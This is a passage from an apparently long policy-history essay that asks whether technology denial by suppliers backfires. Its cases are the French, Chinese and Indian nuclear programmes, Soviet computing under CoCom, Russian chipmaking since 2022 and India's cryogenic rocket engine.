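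*Can we still rely on nuclear deterrence?* (Meta-Defense, 2020) points out that Britain suffered the same American pressure over Suez but drew the opposite lesson and moved closer to Washington. Britain already had a bomb, but this had not spared it the humiliation. Francis Perrin, one of the two heads of the CEA, used this example in July 1959 to warn President Charles de Gaulle that nuclear weapons would bring France little except prestige. France went ahead with its test in the Sahara in February 1960.

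### Would France have built a bomb anyway?

The argument that denial led to the French bomb is that American secrecy left France to build its own or go without. French officials also resented the help Britain received from 1958. But the main French decisions came eight to ten years after the Act, and they followed defeats and quarrels that had little to do with access to technology.

In January 1963, de Gaulle also turned down an American offer of Polaris missiles, mainly because he wanted a force under French control. President John F. Kennedy had agreed the month before to sell Britain the missiles for its submarines, and then offered them to France on similar terms, which would normally have placed the missiles under NATO. France had neither the submarines nor suitable warheads, so the offer was worth less to it than to Britain. A more generous American policy might have changed the force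 de Gaulle built, but it probably would not have made him give it up.

Distrust of American protection is a better explanation, and French officials expressed that distrust bluntly in private. In 1962 the ambassador in Washington wrote that the French force was mostly meant to trigger the use of American weapons without consulting the Americans. De Gaulle called the force "the starter". Pelopidas and Philippe, in *Unfit for purpose*, quote both remarks from French records, but they doubt that any strategy drove the programme. The government signed a contract for a prototype nuclear bomber in April 1957, a year before Prime Minister Félix Gaillard formally ordered a test. As late as November 1961, with 50 bombers on order, the head of the armed forces reported that no service had done a worthwhile study of which weapons France needed.

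On their account, a group of officials, engineers and manufacturers kept the programme going and left politicians to justify it afterwards. This is also evidence against denial as the cause, since the group already had money, plutonium and a domestic aircraft industry. American refusals probably delayed the first French bomb, compared with giving France the kind of help Britain received, and made France more determined not to need such help again.

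### American refusals and quiet help

Denial could shape a weapon without stopping it, as it did with France's bombers. In spring 1959 the French air force wanted an aircraft twice the size of the prototype, which would have needed either four engines or two larger ones from the United States. The armed forces minister cancelled the larger plane that August because of the cost, the engineering risks and the difficulty of getting American engines. France settled for a smaller bomber that could not return from its Soviet targets.

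France then asked the United States for tanker aircraft to refuel the bombers in flight. The Kennedy administration opposed an independent French force but agreed to sell France 12 tankers. Pelopidas and Philippe calculate that the bombers still could not have reached Moscow. French land-based missiles used guidance equipment that relied on American patents and know-how. In 1974, American intelligence gave French planners the locations of Soviet air-defence missiles.

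Pelopidas and Philippe conclude that the force was neither independent nor a credible deterrent until 1974 at the earliest, when a third missile submarine had entered service. If they are right, France needed 13.5 years after the Act to test its first bomb and at least 28 to build an independent, credible deterrent. The force was useful sooner by the less demanding standard of some French strategists, who thought that even a small chance of a French strike would deter an attack.

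President Richard Nixon decided in 1970 to help France in secret, having concluded that the United States could not stop the French nuclear programme. American law still restricted what officials could pass on, so they used "negative guidance", telling French scientists whether their work was heading in the right direction without giving them the answer. In *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, published by WMD Junction, the French strategic analyst Bruno Tertrais argues that, as far as is publicly known, the United States never gave France a warhead design or anything similar that France could not have developed alone. France stayed more independent than Britain in its technology, industry and operations.

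A 1946 US law cut off nuclear help to both Britain and France. Britain regained that help after 12 years, while France waited 24 years and received less. Britain's nuclear force ended up more dependent on the United States. The comparison covers only two countries, and French leaders already valued independence more. Still, it suggests that lasting denial influenced how self-sufficient these states became more than whether they built a bomb.

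### China after the Soviet withdrawal

In January 1955, Mao Zedong decided to build nuclear weapons, during a crisis over Taiwan in which the United States had raised the possibility of using its own. The timing is the best evidence that denial did not cause the Chinese programme, since the Soviet Union did not refuse China anything important until more than four years later.

The Soviet Union gave China extensive help, including a research reactor, designs and equipment for plants to produce weapons material, and training for Chinese scientists. In October 1957 it also promised a sample bomb. It withdrew that promise in June 1959, as relations deteriorated, and called its specialists home in the summer of 1960. They took many blueprints with them and left some plants unfinished.

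China tested its first device in October 1964, a little over five years after the refusal and four after the specialists left. Chinese engineers had to complete and run the plants themselves, but the Soviet Union had already chosen the processes, trained many of the people and delivered much of the equipment. The project was code-named 596 after the year and month of the Soviet letter, so the refusal clearly made those involved more determined. It probably also slowed them down, because a sample bomb would have saved them a lot of design work. China didn't go back to the Soviet Union as a supplier, and it designed its later warheads itself, though its first missiles were based on Soviet models.

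### India had access first

India obtained the essential equipment for its first nuclear test, in 1974, as foreign aid. Canada agreed in 1955 to provide a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and in 1956 the United States agreed to supply its heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. The reactor started up in July 1960. According to the Nuclear Museum, it produced most of the weapons-grade plutonium used in the test.

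Both suppliers attached conditions but required little inspection. The agreement with Canada, quoted by Abraham and Ramana, required India to use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only". India later described its test as a peaceful nuclear explosion, of the kind engineers might use for mining or digging canals. But in *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider 1974), a State Department cable sent on the day of the test, an American official recalled that Washington had warned India in 1970 that it would not regard such an explosion as peaceful. A month after the test, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told Canada's foreign minister that the American safeguards had been "lousy".

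India could have begun developing nuclear weapons much earlier than it did. The Hindu reports that in May 1964, five months before China's first test, American intelligence analysts judged that India was already in a position to do so. China's tests then changed the argument inside the Indian government. The National Interest's *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'* describes how they worried Indian strategists from 1964 onwards.

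Status was the other motive. In February 1972, the State Department's intelligence bureau thought India's strongest incentive to test might be its desire for the status of a nuclear power. The bureau listed the likely loss of foreign help among the reasons not to test. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) reproduces these assessments and cites the historian George Perkovich, who inferred that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the final preparations in September 1972. In March of that year, American diplomats in Canada had warned that pressure on India would make a test more likely.

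So India's leaders expected to lose some of their access if they tested, and tested anyway. The refusal came after the test, so it can't have forced them to find their own way to a bomb. Suppliers' help contributed more to India's first test than their refusals did. This supports the statistical finding that sensitive help makes weapons easier to acquire, even though Kroenig's definition of such help did not count CIRUS.

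### The origin of the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The test persuaded Kissinger to bring the main exporters together. The United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. They agreed to show "restraint" in selling the most sensitive technology and drew up a list of items that would require international inspection. An American official who helped negotiate the rules wrote that they closed many loopholes but couldn't prevent "indigenous" development of nuclear weapons.

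France was the hardest member to recruit. It had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and feared looking like part of a cartel. American officials considered its lack of cooperation the greatest potential obstacle to effective nuclear export controls, and expected West Germany and Japan to stay out if France did. Kissinger won France over by promising that the group would decide by consensus, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The group then operated on the "lowest common denominator".

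A state that gets past denial can thus become a supplier, and later controls then need its agreement. France had already helped Israel by then, and it assisted South Africa with nuclear and military technology between 1964 and 1979. *Nuclear twins* found that this partnership benefited both countries' programmes. French exporters who had developed their own technology had fewer American conditions to observe when they sold it, though American secrecy after 1946 did not by itself make France a supplier.

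The group was also weaker in its early years than its reputation suggests. It stopped meeting in 1978 because members disagreed about whether to demand inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. They agreed to require these inspections only after the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's programme. Until then, each country decided for itself whether to refuse India nuclear supplies. When Canada stopped providing fuel and equipment after the test, the Soviet Union filled the gap.

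### The fuel dispute at Tarapur

India had two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, which began commercial operation in 1969. They ran on enriched uranium, which the United States had agreed in 1963 to supply for 30 years. Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the Indian Parliament (1978) that India produced no enriched uranium, though its other power stations didn't need it.

In 1978 Congress prohibited nuclear exports to states that would not open all their facilities to inspection. India replied that the new law could not change an agreement made in 1963. Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982), a transcript from India's upper house, records how the dispute developed. In late 1980 the United States released two more shipments of fuel, but only one had arrived by October 1982. American officials then proposed that France take over deliveries.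 One member of the house urged the government to arrange a domestic supply. The foreign minister preferred to preserve the agreement because it contained terms that India wanted.

France took over and supplied fuel until 1993, when the original agreement expired. Russia was still supplying fuel in 2006. Three decades after the first difficulties, India therefore had no domestic replacement for Tarapur's fuel, largely because other governments kept supplying it and India didn't need one.

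The lack of spare parts caused more lasting trouble. After the United States embargoed them, engineers had to cut both reactors' output by nearly a quarter, from 210 to 160 megawatts each, according to Business India (1993). Another country can replace lost uranium supplies fairly easily, but parts for an American reactor mostly came from the company that built it.

### Domestic reactors and the 1998 tests

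Indian engineers did much better with reactors of the type they had learned from Canada. When Canada withdrew, one power reactor it had supplied was running in Rajasthan and a second was unfinished. India completed the second by itself. In 1983 it started up a reactor near Madras that still used the basic Canadian design but was built without a foreign contractor. The time to first product was about nine years.

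India took much longer to match foreign performance. Its standard reactor had a capacity of about 220 megawatts for decades, and its first 540-megawatt reactor started in 2005. Canada had operated reactors of roughly that size since 1971. This 34-year gap was partly a choice, because India's grids were too small for large units in the early years.

Goswami treats the programme as a leading example of a country outlasting denial, but acknowledges that it took decades and diverted money from other needs. *Nine nuclear reactors under construction as India advances to 100 GW capacity* (IANS, 2026) reports on an official Indian factsheet that similarly describes self-reliance as a way to overcome past fuel embargoes. But Homi Bhabha, who founded India's nuclear programme, had planned for self-reliance in the 1950s, when Canada and the United States were eager to help, so the embargoes made an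 existing policy harder to abandon.

The military programme continued too. In 1985 India opened a larger research reactor of its own, which gave it plutonium that no foreign supplier had a claim to. Even so, 24 years passed between India's first test and its next. In 1995 the government called off preparations for a test after American officials detected them and protested. A new government went ahead in May 1998, announced five explosions, and accepted another round of American sanctions. By then a treaty banning all tests was open for signature, and Indian leaders feared they would soon lose the chance to test. Suppliers could penalise India for testing and probably helped to delay it, but India had been able to make nuclear explosives since before the cut-off.

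### What the uranium shortage cost

Natural uranium became the programme's worst bottleneck. *India's Worsening Uranium Shortage* (Curtis, 2007), by an analyst at an American government laboratory, estimated that India could produce at most 430 tonnes a year. Its heavy-water reactors needed 455 tonnes to run at 70% of capacity. 430 tonnes would have supported about 66%, but the reactors ran at only 53% in the first eight months of 2006. The first fuel loads for new reactors, the weapons programme and optimistic production estimates could each explain part of the difference.

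India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, estimated in *Management of fuel for Pressurised Heavy Water Reactors* (2008) that the fuel shortage had reduced electricity generation by 21.8 billion kilowatt-hours over about five years, worth almost 60 billion rupees (roughly $1.4 billion). Between 2002 and 2007 the capacity of the heavy-water reactors rose by about half, from 2,400 to 3,580 megawatts, while their annual output fell slightly.

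The auditor blamed Indian officials more than foreign suppliers. The officials had approved four new reactors knowing that fuel would be short, delayed opening mines, and left more than 93,000 tonnes of ore waiting for processing. The report's figures cast doubt on the auditor's view that India had enough uranium for its plans. The planned reactors would need 101,600 tonnes over their lifetimes, and only 71,000 of the roughly 107,000 tonnes that geologists had found were worth mining.

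Curtis was blunter, writing that by normal standards India had no true uranium reserves. The ore in its working mines contained between 0.03% and 0.06% uranium oxide, compared with 14% at one Canadian deposit. Neither explanation is sufficient without denial. Mining delays are common, but a country that can import uranium doesn't have to run its reactors at half power while it resolves them.

India was much more successful with heavy water than with uranium. The United States had supplied the heavy water for CIRUS, but by 2008 India's own plants had stockpiled enough for the planned reactors until 2020. Given time and money, Indian engineers could acquire the industrial skill to produce heavy water, but they could not improve the country's uranium ore.

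### The 2008 waiver

By the mid-2000s the United States wanted India as a partner against China. In 2005 President George W. Bush promised to reopen civilian nuclear trade, and India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities and accept inspections of the civilian ones. The Asian Age's *SOS on uranium fuel supply* (2008) reported that the head of India's nuclear power company, whose reactors were running at 48% of capacity, had publicly urged the government to conclude the deal. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule requiring full inspections. India kept its weapons and did not have to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

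The end of denial offers an unusual test of its effects. If suppliers' refusals had held back both fuel and reactors, both should have arrived once trade resumed. Fuel did arrive, with Canada among the new suppliers. In late 2009 a minister told the Indian Parliament that 11 of the country's 17 reactors were short of domestic uranium, while three that used imported uranium ran at maximum capacity. The other three were closed for maintenance. By 2010 capacity use had recovered to as much as 70%, according to Business Standard. Imports for civilian reactors also left more of India's own uranium available for weapons.

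The chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission had hoped to import 40,000 megawatts of reactors by 2020, but Gupta and Ramana (2019), in *A Decade After the Nuclear Deal*, found that none had been built. They blamed high costs and troubled foreign designs, and described local protests that led the government to abandon a site. Suppliers also objected to an Indian law that could make them pay for accidents. All the capacity India added in the decade after the deal came from reactors begun before it.

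Denial therefore explains much of the fuel shortage but only a modest part of India's slow growth in nuclear power. In 1954 Bhabha predicted that India would have 8,000 megawatts by 1980. India passed that figure only in the 2020s, and in August 2026 its 24 reactors had a capacity of 8,780 megawatts. South Korea, which gave up its weapons programme and kept its access to foreign technology, had about twice that capacity by 2005, although it was far richer. India has approved ten more heavy-water reactors of its own design.

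## Soviet computing under CoCom and Russian chips since 2022

India could build the same basic reactor for decades and still get useful electricity from it, but Soviet computer makers had to meet a rising standard because Western machines improved every few years. Western governments restricted what the Soviet Union could buy from 1949 until it broke up in 1991, which is long enough to judge whether its first products ever led to parity with Western ones.

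### What CoCom controlled

CoCom's 17 members were the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and, eventually, Australia. Their officials met in Paris to negotiate the control lists, and every member had a veto. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) lists computers, software, telecoms equipment and metalworking machinery among the civilian goods that CoCom restricted. The limits for computers depended mainly on processing speed, so officials had to keep raising them as ordinary machines got faster.

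A CoCom member that wanted to sell a restricted item had to show that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to use it militarily. During the détente of the 1970s, members asked for thousands of these exceptions a year. In one case, the Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably made Soviet missiles more accurate.

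CoCom was never a complete embargo. In 1978 the US Commerce Department refused fewer than 5% of applications to export to the Soviet Union, according to *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023), a review from Stanford's Hoover Institution. That figure understates how much trade the controls prevented, since companies seldom apply for licences they don't expect to get.

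In 1976 a Pentagon task force argued that knowing how to make a product mattered more than the product itself, and American officials began to widen the controls to cover such know-how. They also found it hard to remove old items from the controls. In the 1980s the Pentagon still wanted to restrict personal computers that, in The Economist's words, "could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places".

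### From original designs to copies of IBM

Soviet engineers began with their own designs. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev had a working electronic computer by 1951, and his later institute in Moscow designed the BESM-6, which a state commission accepted in 1967. The BESM-6 could perform about a million operations a second, roughly a third of the speed of the CDC 6600, the fastest American computer of 1964. The best Soviet computers were therefore a few years behind American ones. The Soviet Union's greater weakness was that each factory made its own type of computer, and programs written for one type would not run on another.

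IBM had solved this problem with the System/360, announced in 1964, a family of small and large computers that all ran the same programs. Soviet planners called for a similar family in 1966 and named it Ryad, meaning "row". The engineer who took charge of the pilot project in February 1967 recounts Ryad's development in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. The government wanted a plan based on IBM's design within six months. Scientists at Lebedev's institute were sceptical, but the country had very little software of its own, and a compatible machine could run IBM's.

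Accounts of when the Soviet government settled on IBM's design differ by about five years. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, wrote that a senior Soviet academician had leaked the decision in about 1964, while the official history dates it to December 1969 and the pilot project's chief to the end of that year. By then officials had explored cooperation with French companies and licences from the computer makers ICL, in Britain, and Siemens, in Germany. The licence talks failed partly because the government didn't provide the foreign currency in time. The American embargo ruled out a deal with IBM, but Soviet bookshops sold translations of some IBM manuals.

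Because planners couldn't license the American machine, they copied it and dropped plans to develop several domestic designs further. Denial therefore affected their choice, but not in the way the backfire claim predicts. Some original work continued, notably on the Elbrus computers at Lebedev's institute, although their structure resembled that of an American Burroughs machine.

Five East European countries joined the Ryad project in 1969, and the first models went into production in 1972. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers (1978)* calls the family "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's System/360, but according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), no Ryad model exactly matched any IBM one, because engineers had to adapt the designs to the components they could get. An East German model ran IBM's operating system without modification,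 but Hungarian engineers failed to get an IBM program to run on a smaller model.

Soviet chip designers also copied Western designs. A US government report on Soviet technology collection, enclosed with a letter from the senior CIA official Robert Gates (Gates, 1985, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*), traces most Soviet chips to a Western original. Soviet engineers even kept part of Intel's product number in the name of their version of its 8080A microprocessor.

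### How far behind the Soviet Union was

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) measures the gap by comparing when each country first delivered equivalent products. The table combines these figures with the agency's 1980 estimate for general-purpose computers and two other sets of estimates. Lind and Mastanduno cite the US Defense Department's figures for microelectronics, which drew on documents from a KGB defector. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* cites a 1986 CIA report on the semiconductor industry.

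| Date | Technology | Years behind the United States |
|---|---|---:|
| Mid-1970s | General-purpose computers | about 7 |
| Mid-1970s | Microelectronics (Defense Department) | 10–12 |
| 1985 | Large general-purpose computers (Ryad) | 7–8 |
| 1985 | Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| 1985 | Memory chips | 3–5 |
| 1985 | High-performance disk drives | about 10 |
| Mid-1980s | Microelectronics (Defense Department) | 4–6 |
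| 1986 | Semiconductor industry | 8–9 |

The gap in general-purpose computers barely changed in a decade. The estimates for chips are harder to reconcile, with a gap of four to six years in single products and eight to nine in the whole industry. Much of that difference could arise because a first delivery may be a small batch of unreliable parts. The CIA noted in 1985 that the American lead would be at least several years longer if quantity and quality were counted.

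The Soviet Union was furthest behind in the most demanding equipment. The first American commercial supercomputer, the Cray-1, reached a customer in 1976. By 1985 the CIA had not yet seen a Soviet equivalent.

### Why a large industry didn't catch up

Copying gave the Soviet Union its first products fairly quickly, but tied every new one to a foreign model. Intel introduced the 8080 in 1974, and a Soviet version existed by 1978. Intel released the more powerful 8086 that same year, and its Soviet counterpart followed in 1983. Copying more chips could not close this gap unless each copy took less time.

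In practice the delay was likely to grow. The CIA estimated that a Soviet team needed between one and four years to work out how a foreign microprocessor was made. According to the report that Gates circulated, newer chips would take longer, since engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and then master more complicated manufacturing. The designers of the Ryad computers had a similar problem, because they had to keep following IBM's new designs for their machines to keep running IBM's software.

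Low output made it harder for Soviet factories to improve their manufacturing. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet production was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. American manufacturers credited much of their improvement in yield to high volumes, which quickly exposed the steps that ruined the most chips.

The Soviet Union also had trouble using complete foreign factories. In the mid-1970s it bought a plant from a Japanese firm to make plated-wire memory, an early form of computer memory, in Yerevan. The firm handed over the plant in December 1976, the year it stopped making the product itself. The plant could in theory produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of its capacity. Output was low because of poor Soviet metals rather than the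 Japanese machines.

Central planning discouraged managers from fixing such problems. They were rewarded for meeting production quotas, and stopping a line to introduce a better process put the quota at risk. Secrecy kept institutes from learning what others had worked out, and design institutes sometimes designed machines that the factories couldn't build. Ministries also competed with each other. The electronics ministry, which supplied chips to another ministry's minicomputer factories, decided to make its own minicomputers.

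Demand for computers was weak too. The chief of the Ryad pilot project recalled that few potential users in the 1960s could name a problem they urgently needed a computer to solve. Even equipment the West sold freely could go to waste. Merton cites a 1975 survey in which 85% of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers.

CoCom did little to protect Soviet computer makers from foreign competition, because the state already controlled imports and decided which machines most organisations received. Such protection is the main way denial is supposed to help an industry. CoCom could take inputs away from Soviet makers, but it gave them few new customers. In a country with open markets, denial would bring domestic makers many more.

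### Espionage and the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

The Soviet government worked hard to get around the controls. According to Lind and Mastanduno, about 1,000 KGB agents were trying to steal foreign technology by the early 1980s, including some 60 at the consulate near Silicon Valley. A commission that oversaw weapons development gathered requests from Soviet designers and assigned them to the intelligence services and trade officials. It issued more than 3,500 requests a year in the early 1980s, and the services and officials met about a third of them.

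This material included documents on the American F-18 fighter, which the Soviets estimated saved them five years in developing a new aircraft radar. They also acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and early 1980s. The CIA wrote that Zelenograd, the centre of Soviet microelectronics near Moscow, "was equipped, literally from scratch, with Western technology". The Soviet Union therefore had a large chip industry but never came close to being independent of foreign suppliers.

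The most notorious leak involved machine tools. In 1987 American intelligence analysts found that new Soviet submarines had far quieter propellers than the Soviet Union had been able to make before. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, had broken CoCom's rules by supplying advanced computer-controlled milling equipment, which ended up at a Leningrad shipyard. Toshiba at first refused the Soviets, but reconsidered when it learned that French companies were selling them similar machines.

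The sale was worth $17 million. Estimates of the military damage reached $30 billion, but Merton notes that this figure relied mainly on an exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace all its nuclear submarines. The Soviet navy got the propellers by importing the tools to make them. A country that can smuggle in a few excellent machines has less reason to start the long process of learning to build them. The historian Chris Miller argues that copying also had a drawback in chipmaking, because by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western production line, the West was using newer technology.

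### Did the controls cause the gap?

Most of the studies that Levin and colleagues reviewed attribute the lag to the Soviet system. Even those designed to measure the effect of export controls found little evidence of a large effect. Levin and colleagues add that the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, and the gap did not close. In *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (1981), the RAND analyst Thane Gustafson urged caution about claims for stricter controls while the Soviet Union remained so poor at using the technology it got. In its 1986 report, the CIA described controls as only "possibly" a cause of the lag in semiconductors.

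Other analysts think the controls had more effect. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that they "probably" delayed Soviet military development. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated that they contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The unmet requests for foreign technology also suggest that the controls had an effect, since Soviet designers wouldn't have kept asking for things they could easily make or buy. An Asia Times commentary argues that the controls of the 1980s created the conditions for the later failure of Russia's microelectronics industry.

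The relaxation of 1969 is limited evidence about the embargo's effect, because it was partial and coincided with the decision to copy IBM, which would have left Soviet computers years behind under any export policy. The Defense Department's figures show the gap in microelectronics shrinking by about half between the mid-1970s and mid-1980s, when large amounts of Western equipment were reaching Soviet factories. If those figures are right, access to equipment mattered, and a tighter embargo would have slowed the industry. But the department was campaigning for stricter controls at the time, which gave it a reason to stress how much leaked equipment had helped.

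Products that CoCom released from its lists at different times could provide better evidence. If controls mattered, the Soviet lag should have shrunk faster for released products than for similar ones that stayed on the lists. Factory records could also show whether production lines stood idle because they lacked banned parts or because domestic parts were bad. In Yerevan, at least, the problem was domestic materials.

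The Soviet chemical industry faced few controls, but Hanson found that its plants stayed dependent on Western suppliers even after importing much of their equipment. Managers at one plant made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and turning three times anticlockwise. This dependence suggests that the Soviet system would have kept computing behind even if the West had sold it everything. The controls probably lengthened the lag somewhat, perhaps by the few years that Mountain suggested, but there is no sign that they made Soviet industry more capable.

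### Russian processors after 2022

In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev singled out microelectronics and computers as technologies that would revive the economy, according to the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies*. Central planning then collapsed along with the Soviet Union, and CoCom closed soon afterwards. This removed both suspected causes of the lag, but the electronics industry also lost most of the state money that had kept it running. Russian buyers turned to imports, and by the 2010s Russia's best processors were made in Taiwan.

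The Russian companies MCST and Baikal Electronics designed the Elbrus and Baikal chips. The Elbrus line descends from the Soviet computers of that name. TSMC manufactured both companies' leading models on its 28- and 16-nanometre processes. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Taiwan joined the Western export controls and TSMC stopped supplying Russian customers, which left both companies without a factory that could make their designs.

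Russia's own chipmakers could not take over the work. Tom's Hardware's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool* reports that the two main chipmakers, Mikron and Angstrem, manufacture at 90 to 250 nanometres. If transistor density followed these nominal sizes, a 90-nanometre chip would hold about a tenth as many transistors as a 28-nanometre chip of the same area. The designers would have to start again with a much simpler processor.

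Even the older Russian production lines rely on foreign machines. heise online's *Chip production* cites Dutch media reports that Russian chipmakers had imported obsolete ASML equipment from China. The government has therefore been funding the development of domestic lithography machines. The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC) developed the first with Planar, a company in Belarus.

| Machine | Resolution or chip generation | Position in 2025 and 2026 |
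|---|---:|---|
| First ZNTC and Planar machine | 350 nm | Passed tests in December 2024; on sale since the end of 2025 |
| Next ZNTC optical machine | 130 nm | In development; production planned from 2027 |
| ZNTC electron-beam machine | 150 nm | In development |
| First EUV prototype | 40 nm | Planned for 2026–2028 |
| Second EUV machine | 28 nm | Planned for 2029–2032 |

The 350-nanometre machine improves on its predecessor by exposing an area of 22 by 22 millimetres at a time instead of 3.2 by 3.2, and by handling 200-millimetre wafers instead of 150-millimetre ones, according to www1.ru's *First 350 Nanometer Photolithographer in Russia Developed in Zelenograd* (2025). Defence Security Asia's *Russia Breaks Sanctions Wall* links the first buyer to Element Group, a Russian microelectronics company. But Intel used 350-nanometre technology for its Pentium processors in the mid-1990s, and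 Mikron and Angstrem already make finer chips on imported equipment. The machine gives Russia a domestic tool for making simple chips, but it doesn't let Russia make more advanced chips than it already can.

ZNTC's work on chipmaking equipment is also poor evidence that the 2022 cut-off produced a new industry, because it began in 2021, according to www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* (2026). Officials started this work while TSMC was still making Russian processors, though the war and the loss of suppliers probably made it more urgent.

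The next machines would be more useful to Russian chipmakers. In 2025 ZNTC expected to finish developing its 130-nanometre machine in 2026, and it now plans to start production in 2027. Frontier India's *Russia Quietly Finishes Its First 150 nm Lithography Machine* reports that two prototypes of a 150-nanometre system were in testing in 2026. ZNTC's 150-nanometre system uses an electron beam, which draws a pattern bit by bit and is normally too slow for mass production.

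The EUV programme is far more ambitious. According to DIGITIMES, the plan is to use a xenon light source instead of the tin droplets in ASML's machines, to reduce contamination and maintenance. The first prototype would process a little over five wafers an hour, compared with well over 100 for ASML's production machines. If the second machine arrives on time, and Russia also has all the other tools a modern fab needs, it could regain the 28-nanometre level between seven and ten years after losing access to it. TSMC began mass production at that level in 2011.

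### A large industry without a capable rival

The Soviet Union had excellent scientists, a large home market and a government willing to spend heavily for decades, all of which should help a state overcome denial. It still failed to match American computers in more than 40 years. Russia has less money and a smaller market, and its first domestic lithography machine is about 30 years behind the frontier. This record is evidence against the claim that denial reliably creates capable rivals. It is also little evidence that denial works equally well against any state, because so much of the Soviet failure was internal. Chinese firms face much stronger competition than Soviet ones did and have been far better at absorbing foreign technology.

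The Soviet computer industry lagged, but it was good enough for many weapons. The CIA believed high-priority military projects got the computers they needed. Soviet engineers made up for unreliable parts by putting three computers on each intercontinental missile, and in the flight tests the agency knew of, the failure of a single computer had never caused a mission to fail. Projects that needed enormous amounts of calculation had no similar workaround, and the agency judged that the lack of fast computers had delayed, weakened or ruled out the most demanding military systems. It expected missile defence to be among the worst affected.

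## Rocket engines, satellite navigation and supercomputers

The effects of denial on Soviet computing are hard to separate from those of central planning. Five narrower cases from India, France and China show more clearly what a state denied a technology could still buy, what it already knew and what it had to learn on its own.

| Case | What was denied, and when | What existed already | First product | Parity | Remaining foreign inputs |
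|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: cryogenic rocket engine | Russian manufacturing know-how, 1993 | Designs and a small test engine | 2014 (20 years) | 2014 in efficiency | Design experience from Russian engines |
| India: PARAM supercomputer | The larger of two Cray models, 1987 | Skilled engineers, few fast computers | 1991 (4 years) | Not reached | Processors |
| France: Plan Calcul | American supercomputer, 1965 | Several computer makers | Business computers only, about 1970 | Not reached | Licensed American design |
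| China: supercomputers | Intel processors, 2015 | Domestic processors since 2006 | 2016 (1 year) | 2016 to 2018 | Network chips, some Intel processors |
| China: BeiDou navigation | No formal refusal; project approved in 1994 | Satellites and rockets | 2000 (6 years) | 2020 (26 years) | Swiss clocks on some earlier satellites |

### India's cryogenic engine

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which gives a rocket more push per kilogram of propellant than other fuels. India wanted one to lift two-tonne communications satellites towards orbits 36,000 kilometres up. According to a history in Frontline, the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) began work on cryogenic propulsion in 1971 but closed the project a few years later. In the mid-1970s a French company offered to transfer its hydrogen engine technology for 10 million rupees, but ISRO declined because it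 was busy learning to build a different French engine. When ISRO asked for the technology in the late 1980s, the price was 10 billion rupees.

By then ISRO had tested an engine with one tonne of thrust and drawn up plans for a 12-tonne one. It estimated that developing a cryogenic engine would take about 15 years without imported technology and six with it. In January 1991 it signed a contract with the Soviet agency Glavkosmos for two finished rocket stages (each an engine with its tanks) and the technology to make more.

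The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven countries had set up in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles. Cryogenic engines are a poor choice for missiles, but American officials worried about what else Indian engineers would learn from the transfer. In May 1992 the State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) announced a two-year ban on American trade with both organisations. Washington also offered Russia, which had inherited the contract, $400 million of work on the International Space Station and access to the commercial launch market. The Indian contract was worth about $128 million. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) recounts that an ISRO official had predicted Moscow would give in, but "no one in ISRO was willing to listen". On 16 July 1993 Russia told India that it could not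 transfer the technology.

Russia still sold India the hardware, supplying seven flight-ready stages and two mock-ups for ground study under a revised contract. The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* reported that some Indian scientists said they had the drawings too. Down To Earth's *Indian officials optimistic* (1993) reported that ISRO officials were confident that summer that they could manage alone.

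India's own engine failed to ignite on its first flight in April 2010, and ISRO lost the satellite. According to SpaceNews, engineers redesigned some components and a second attempt succeeded on 5 January 2014. That was 20 and a half years after the Russian notice, and five years longer than ISRO's estimate for working alone.

India's engine matched foreign ones at about the same time, at least in efficiency. In the Lok Sabha's *Cryogenic Technology* (2014), the government stated that the engine produced as much thrust for each kilogram of propellant burned per second as other countries' engines. The standard had changed slowly. America's RL-10, the first engine of this kind, had flown in 1963 and was still in service. India still relied on European rockets for its heavier satellites, and its larger cryogenic engine first flew in 2017.

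ISRO estimated that the transfer would have given India a domestic engine around 1997. That was probably optimistic, since the first flight with a ready-made Russian stage came only in 2001. Even so, the refusal probably delayed the engine by about a decade. The contract itself had also diverted ISRO from the 12-tonne engine that the government had approved two months before the signing.

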